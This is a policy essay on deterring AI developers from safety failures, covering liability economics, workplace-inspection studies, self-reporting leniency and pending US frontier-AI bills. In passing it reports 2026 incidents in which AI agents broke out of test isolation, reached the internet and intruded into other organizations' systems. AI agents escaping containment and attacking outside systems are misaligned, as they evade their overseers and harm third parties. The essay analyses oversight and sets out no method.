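Legal costs are another omission. A company under investigation has to search its records, pay lawyers and prepare executives to testify, even if it never pays a fine. But a developer that can afford a $1.5 billion fine can probably also afford these costs.

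An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the threat of one might deter someone who would approve almost any fine as a business expense. However, federal courts have rarely imprisoned senior executives over safety failures. A manager who skips a test may get a bonus for launching early and leave before the company pays the fine. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the company as a single decision-maker.

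### When liability works worse than rules

The law can make a company pay for harm after an accident, or it can require precautions beforehand. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares the two approaches. Under liability, the company chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the company spends, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The probability that someone sues is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a company can't pay out more than it has. Society would prefer the company to minimize x + p(x) × h. The company therefore spends too little if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.

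**Harm larger than the company's assets.** Frontier developers could easily pay for an intrusion like July's, but not for a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that costly, OpenAI could not cover a tenth of the damage even if it could turn its whole $1.25 trillion valuation into cash.

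The company could not do that, because its valuation would collapse after such a disaster and it was already losing money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

Even under generous assumptions, the threat of liability can be too weak to make a company take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a $100 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. On average, it would save society $1.6 billion, or 16 times its cost. But if the company has $1.25 trillion to lose and a 50% chance of being successfully sued after a disaster, the precaution would save the company only $62.5 million on average, which is less than it costs.

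**Developers don't pay for harm that nobody traces or sues over.** Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's agents entered had not noticed. If victims generally discover only one intrusion in three, a developer will on average pay for a third of the harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard remedy, which is to divide the damages by the probability of liability. Here that would mean triple damages, although three victims are far too few to estimate the probability.

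Misuse would often be harder to trace than an intrusion. A criminal who used a chatbot to design a weapon might never reveal which one, and might have used several. Larger damages also wouldn't add to deterrence in the catastrophe described above, because the company would already have lost everything it had.

The question of **who knows more about the risk** usually favors liability. A company knows its own operations better than officials do, so it can choose precautions that fit those operations, whereas a regulator in Shavell's model has to set one standard for everybody. AI developers likewise know more than the government about how their models behave.

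But companies' advantage over regulators in understanding the risks is smaller than it looks. OpenAI took a week after the intrusion to identify its own agents as the likely cause. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that regulation can also correct for companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands better. Intelligence agencies may know more than any developer about which hacking skills hostile governments lack. A regulator with only a handful of companies to supervise could also study each one and set different requirements for each.

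Shavell's conditions favor setting rules in advance for catastrophic risks, but liability is still useful for smaller harms. He found that combining the two is often best. Regulators can then set a somewhat lower minimum standard than they would with rules alone, because the threat of liability gives the riskier companies a reason to exceed it. If liability is too weak to influence anyone, the rules alone must control the risk.

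The model's assumption that every company obeys the standard makes regulation look more effective than it would be. A developer that can skip a required test undetected has much the same incentive problem as one that can avoid being sued.

### Evidence from workplaces

There are no good studies of whether punishment makes frontier developers safer. The best evidence about companies comes largely from workplace safety, where regulators deal with enough employers for researchers to compare them.

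*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that officials had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The random choice matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

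Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment or sales.

A later trial covered a federal inspection program for especially dangerous workplaces, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The same three researchers reported in 2023, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9% reduction. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

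These trials measure what happens at a workplace after an inspector visits. They cannot separate the effect of fearing a fine from the effect of being told about a broken guardrail, and they do not show whether other employers became more careful.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, looked at those other employers. From 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces with serious violations. The usual threshold was a fine of $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second got a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened around each of them. The data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit (2024), in *What are the impacts of disclosing occupational safety violations in firms?*

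After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others complied substantially better with the rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He thinks employers mainly feared how their own workers would respond. The American Economic Association warns that the effect may weaken where unions and local newspapers are in decline.

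*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the broadest study and the hardest to interpret, combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. On their own, neither changes in the law nor punishment had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy did, but the results varied between types of study. Combinations of approaches had the most consistent effect.

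Punishment may still affect what companies do. A regulator's inspections may work partly because they can lead to penalties, and failing to find a significant effect does not prove that there is none. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "low". *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016), a response to the review, adds that the review leaves open which combination works and how to mix punishment with persuasion.

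### From thousands of workplaces to a handful of developers

In the workplace studies, companies responded to officials who visited, looked for problems and required changes, even when the fines were small by corporate standards. Inspecting AI companies therefore seems more promising than greatly increasing penalties they don't expect to pay.

The 9% figure does not apply to AI companies. Most workplace injuries are common and fairly well understood, and an inspector can recognize an unguarded saw. Nobody has a list of everything that can go wrong when 1,200 AI agents work together. And with only a handful of companies, nobody could measure a 9% drop in the frequency of a disaster that happens once in several decades.

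Researchers could instead count less serious events, such as AI agents reaching the internet during a test meant to keep them offline. A drop in these events after inspections began would be encouraging. But a developer could also lower its count by looking less carefully, so inspectors would need access to the underlying logs.

Publicity would probably achieve less in AI than it did in Johnson's study. Nearby employers learn something new from a press release about a local factory, whereas every frontier developer heard about Hugging Face within days. Publicity could still help with breaches that have no victim, such as skipping a promised test. Johnson's explanation also suggests that it might work on AI developers, because they compete for a small number of skilled researchers who can easily find other jobs. A developer known for breaking its safety promises might lose some of its researchers.

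The industry's small size helps deterrence because every developer would notice a serious penalty against a competitor, and its lawyers would study the case closely. They would follow a case that officials quietly dropped just as closely.

### Who would do the enforcing?

Federal prosecutions of companies are rare. The US Sentencing Commission counted 99 organizations sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 2022, compared with roughly 64,000 individuals. The number of organizations had fallen from around 300 in 2000. About seven in ten organizations sentenced in the three decades before 2022 had fewer than 50 employees. Large companies more often settle without a conviction, as Boeing eventually did, so these counts understate how often prosecutors act against them.

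The FTC is also short of staff. It had about 1,300 employees at the start of fiscal year 2025, and Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut that to about 1,100. Those employees handle mergers and monopolies as well as deception across most of the economy.

But supervising frontier AI wouldn't take a large workforce. Federal and state workplace safety agencies have about 1,850 inspectors for more than eight million workplaces, or one for about every 4,300, while only six companies signed the Accord. If the government put two resident inspectors in each company, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, it would need 12 inspectors. The agency would still be small with laboratory staff and lawyers to support them.

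Finding the right 12 people would be harder. Most federal civil servants on the standard pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher salaries, as it has for some financial regulators. The government could also hire outside evaluators, but these evaluators often depend on the companies for access to models and sometimes for work.

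Some safety commitments take more expertise to enforce than others. Almost any investigator can check whether a company published an assessment before releasing a model, but judging whether a test environment was properly isolated takes someone with the skill to build one. With few such experts, officials will be tempted to concentrate on paperwork and neglect containment, where the 2026 incidents showed the greater danger.

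### Would punishment make companies hide incidents?

Several of the 2026 incidents became public because developers reported them, and punishing those developers could teach others to keep quiet. Under the deterrence model, this incentive can be strong. Suppose an intrusion carries a $30 million penalty and officials have a one-in-three chance of discovering it on their own. A company that stays silent would expect to pay $10 million on average, compared with $30 million if it reports the intrusion and still has to pay the full penalty.

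The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out a solution in 1994. The government can fine companies that report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Here, that fine might be $9 million. Reporting then costs a company less than staying silent, but the company still expects to pay nearly as much for an intrusion as before, so it has almost as much reason to prevent one.

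Aviation has tried a more generous approach. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

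The FAA set up a confidential reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their certificates, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the FAA can still record the violation but normally imposes no fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports.

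That leniency doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years gets no waiver. The FAA can also act on evidence it finds elsewhere. A similar system for AI developers might protect a company that promptly reported that its agents had reached the internet during a test, but it wouldn't protect one whose agents had gone on to break into a hospital's computers.

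Pilots also have a reason to report that developers mostly lack, since they can lose their living if they are suspended. Leniency is worth little to a company that faces almost no penalty. Cartel enforcement shows how leniency and severe penalties can work together. In 1993 the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members knew that a company that reported second could face large fines and its executives could go to prison.

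A developer that hides an incident usually has no partner competing to report it first. The closest substitutes are victims, outside evaluators and employees who can collect a reward for reporting. The more likely one of them is to come forward, the less officials need to reduce the penalty to get the developer to confess.

The disclosure objection is strongest against punishing a company for what it finds in a voluntary search of its own records, as Anthropic did, and much weaker against punishing one that keeps quiet. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the July attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so that admission is poor evidence that companies will volunteer bad news if officials leave them alone. A lower penalty for prompt reports and a much higher one for concealment would preserve most of the benefit of candor, if the higher penalty is large enough to matter to a frontier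 developer.

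## Proposed federal powers and the arguments over them

No federal statute requires a developer to tell the government when its agents escape, so officials have no penalty they could reduce for companies that report an escape. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require such reports, and some of the bills would also let officials stop a dangerous model. None had become law by early December 2026.

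### The main proposals

The oldest of these proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing program at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses in SB 53. Developers would have to take part and, if officials asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model.

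Nothing in the bill requires approval, although the magazine Reason (2025) described it as "testing and approval before deployment". A developer could take part, receive a report that its model was likely to escape control, and still release the model. The sponsors' promise of "real transparency", in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025), describes the bill better.

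The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is much more detailed. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it had. If it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it would also need an outside organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

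The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Senators have also been negotiating a framework that would go through the Senate Commerce Committee. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that it would be based on a duty of care. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products.

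| Proposal | Enforcer | Who is covered | Power to stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department runs the tests; the bill does not say who collects fines | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Ban on release by developers that do not take part | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce and Justice Departments; state attorneys general who opt in | Same threshold, with more duties for bigger companies | Emergency order against development, release or internal use | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches; up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and up to 10 years in prison if willful |
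| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in a year | Order to slow or shut down | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Senate Commerce framework | Commerce Department | Still under negotiation | Block on release, possibly through a federal court | Not reported |

Other bills have made less progress. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that in July Senator Mark Warner proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a different kill-switch bill, which would have left companies in control of the switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he needed unanimous consent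 and Rand Paul objected. A bill for mandatory review also failed in the Senate on 29 September, the day of the Accord.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's June proposal would displace state laws on the same frontier risks. The blueprints show that the companies would accept some federal rules, but a blueprint creates no duties and gives no agency any power. A legislator would first have to turn it into a bill.

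### What the bills would have changed in July

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have covered OpenAI once it began training a large enough model, so the Energy Department might have spotted the agents' behavior earlier. But the bill's ban applies only to models that leave the developer's custody. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its own systems, so it could still have run the test as long as it took part in the program.

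Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

The FRONTIER Act would have done more, starting with a requirement that developers report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents include loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. On 20 July OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source of the attack, so its report to the Commerce Department would have been due by 23 July. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that break out of a test and attack another company are a strong example. The department could also have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI's safeguards after the incident.

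Stopping the tests would have been harder. An emergency order requires a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines on the same scale as SB 53. Officials would have had to argue that the agents, having broken into one company, could soon do something far worse elsewhere. The bill provides for a reporting duty and emergency orders, but it gives officials no clear intermediate power to pause a single type of poorly isolated test.

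The penalties are also modest. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, a penalty of $1 million a day is less than 1% of revenue. If the company skipped a three-week test to release a model early, as in the earlier example, it would gain about $290 million in revenue and owe $21 million in penalties. The prison term for willfully defying an emergency order would probably worry executives more.

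State attorneys general could sue if federal officials would not, which is the bill's best safeguard against going unenforced. However, a state's case would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, so a lenient federal settlement could end a tougher state case. Only the Commerce Secretary could order a model stopped.

### Does any proposal require adequate safety?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argue that the proposals share a more basic flaw. They say no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". They want the government to set mandatory standards and penalize developers that fail to evaluate and address frontier risks properly. They also say that each of the three leading developers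 has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

The criticism is plainly right about the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which sets no standard for passing its evaluations. Its supporters see it as a first step. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) argues that the bill is useful mainly as a foundation for later governance. But Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone had to meet a standard.

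The FRONTIER Act is a closer case because it contains a standard. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The licensed organization must assess the largest developers against that standard at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the organization then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

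Suppose the assessor finds that a developer's test environments are poorly isolated. The developer replies on time that it will fix some of them next year, the assessor calls this inadequate, and the developer publishes a summary of the findings as required. The developer has not clearly committed any breach that the bill penalizes. The penalties cover refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but not an inadequate response to the assessor's findings.

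There are two ways around this gap. First, the Commerce Department would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and it could make them demanding. But the penalty clause covers breaches of the section on frameworks, which does not mention those requirements. A court might still apply the penalties to breaches of the requirements, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence. Second, the government could issue an emergency order, but only once the inadequacy has made a catastrophe imminent.

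So ARI is right about what a developer would have to do, but it understates what outsiders would learn. A published finding that a company's safeguards were inadequate would be strong evidence in a negligence case, and customers would read it too. The Senate's duty of care might better satisfy ARI, since "reasonable precautions" is a standard of adequacy, but Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable".

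Congress could add a duty for developers to carry out the assessor's corrections. That would give a private organization something close to the power to issue binding orders, so a government official should probably have to confirm each correction. The standard also needs work, because a developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk.

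### The argument for new powers

The case for legislation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI could be impossible to undo.
2. Existing law mostly acts after harm has happened.
3. Developers can rewrite their voluntary promises.
4. Developers should therefore have a binding duty, and someone should check their work before harm occurs.

The damage in July was repairable, so the first premise depends on harms that have not happened yet. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette.

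The premise doesn't depend on Russell's view, since an AI-assisted pandemic would be irreversible for the people it killed. A better objection is that delay can be irreversible too. If a safety review holds back a model that would have helped find a treatment, some patients will die waiting. That is a good reason to keep reviews short and limit them to models with dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to have no reviews, because a delay of a few weeks postpones a model's benefits, while a catastrophe could kill far more people than the delay would.

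Critics of the second premise can point to the export letter that took Anthropic's models offline three days after their release, and can argue that the threat of a lawsuit influences companies before anyone is hurt. But export law could not have prevented the July intrusion, and the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

The third premise is true, but legislators can also rewrite laws, and a company can improve its own framework faster than Congress can amend a statute. However, changing a law takes public votes, while a developer can drop a promise as soon as it becomes expensive. The FRONTIER Act would only partly fix this, since a developer could still weaken its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days later, as long as the framework stayed above the government's minimum.

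Even if all three premises are true, advance checks might not work, as the reported flaw in Fable's heavily tested safeguards suggests. Isolation is easier to check than a model's overall safety, so the argument is stronger for a duty to isolate dangerous tests than for government approval of every release.

### The argument against them

Opponents first argue that general laws already cover harmful conduct. According to Reuters, Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. But those authorities cover lies and deliberate break-ins much better than they cover a careless test that the developer made no promises about.

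Courts might fill some of that gap. Reason suggested in 2025 that two suits over teenagers' suicides could clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. The parties in one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, have since agreed to settle. Both suits concern people who used a chatbot, so a ruling for a user's family would not necessarily help a stranger whose computers an escaped agent had damaged.

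A second objection is that regulators know less than developers. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he argued that Congress should first understand the technology better, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. This is a fair criticism of a vague mandate, but a weaker one of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, whose main purpose is to give the government the information it lacks. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but a committee without access to unreleased models would learn much less than the Energy Department's testers.

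The FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors to make up for the government's lack of knowledge. ARI notes that an independent market for such work does not yet exist. The developer would choose its assessor, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue that assessor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The government could revoke an assessor's license for missing a serious failure, but the assessor might still be tempted to be lenient with a profitable client. If the Commerce Department took all the time the bill allows to write its rules, the largest developers might not need an assessor until about 18 months after enactment.

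New rules can also favor incumbents, which can afford more lawyers than startups can. This worry applies much more to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill than to the FRONTIER Act. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue test, so a university or small company that trained a large enough model and broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. The fine could bankrupt them, while OpenAI would lose less than 1% of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with billions in revenue, although smaller frontier developers would still have to publish reports on their models and disclose incidents.

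Part of the argument about China is that federal testing could delay releases. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for the Energy Department to finish testing a model. If officials decided that a developer had fully participated only once testing ended, the developer could have to wait months to release the model, while Chinese developers could keep releasing theirs abroad.

Some Democrats use this argument to support legislation. In August, five senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted a statute so that companies would know the rules. This reply is convincing to anyone who accepts restrictions like the ones in June, but someone who wants no restrictions could agree with the senators about June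 and still oppose every bill in the table.

The most serious objection to a stop power is that officials could use it against a company they dislike. The government punished Anthropic over its contract terms in February and, by letter in June, restricted only Anthropic's models. Legislators who distrust this administration would be giving it more power by creating one.

The FRONTIER Act would address much of this. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for an order in writing, describe how the company could fix the problem, if possible, and offer a hearing. The bill's procedure would be the only lawful way for an official to restrict a model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter on those grounds, but not one based on an ordinary concern about foreign military users.

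But the final decision belongs to the Commerce Secretary, the same official who sent the June letter. A provisional order could last 45 days, compared with the 18 days Anthropic's models were restricted, and until it became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A biased official could therefore do more damage than in June before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. Congress could reduce the danger by letting a court review a provisional order within a week, or by requiring the government to go to court first except in a real emergency, as Senate negotiators have discussed.

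### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and pass bills in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them.

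Several Republicans have sponsored AI bills, so four Republican votes seem possible. The President is a bigger obstacle. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even with every Democrat's vote, they would be 11 short in the Senate.

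Some legislators hoped to act before the new Congress meets in January, when unfinished bills lapse. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wants to pass his kill-switch bill in the same period. The Senate talks had reached a standstill by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said then that his committee could not consider the bill until after the election. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

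State law may be the hardest point to settle. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace state frontier safety laws, but on 19 November Trahan proposed keeping those that protect the public better than the federal rules. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. House Democrats have not yet agreed on who would lead the work, because some incoming committee chairs oppose a special AI panel that might take part of their jurisdiction.

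Democrats have something to bargain with because the administration needs Congress to displace most state AI laws. They could offer narrow preemption in exchange for binding federal duties, but they would be trading existing state powers for federal ones that this administration would have to enforce.
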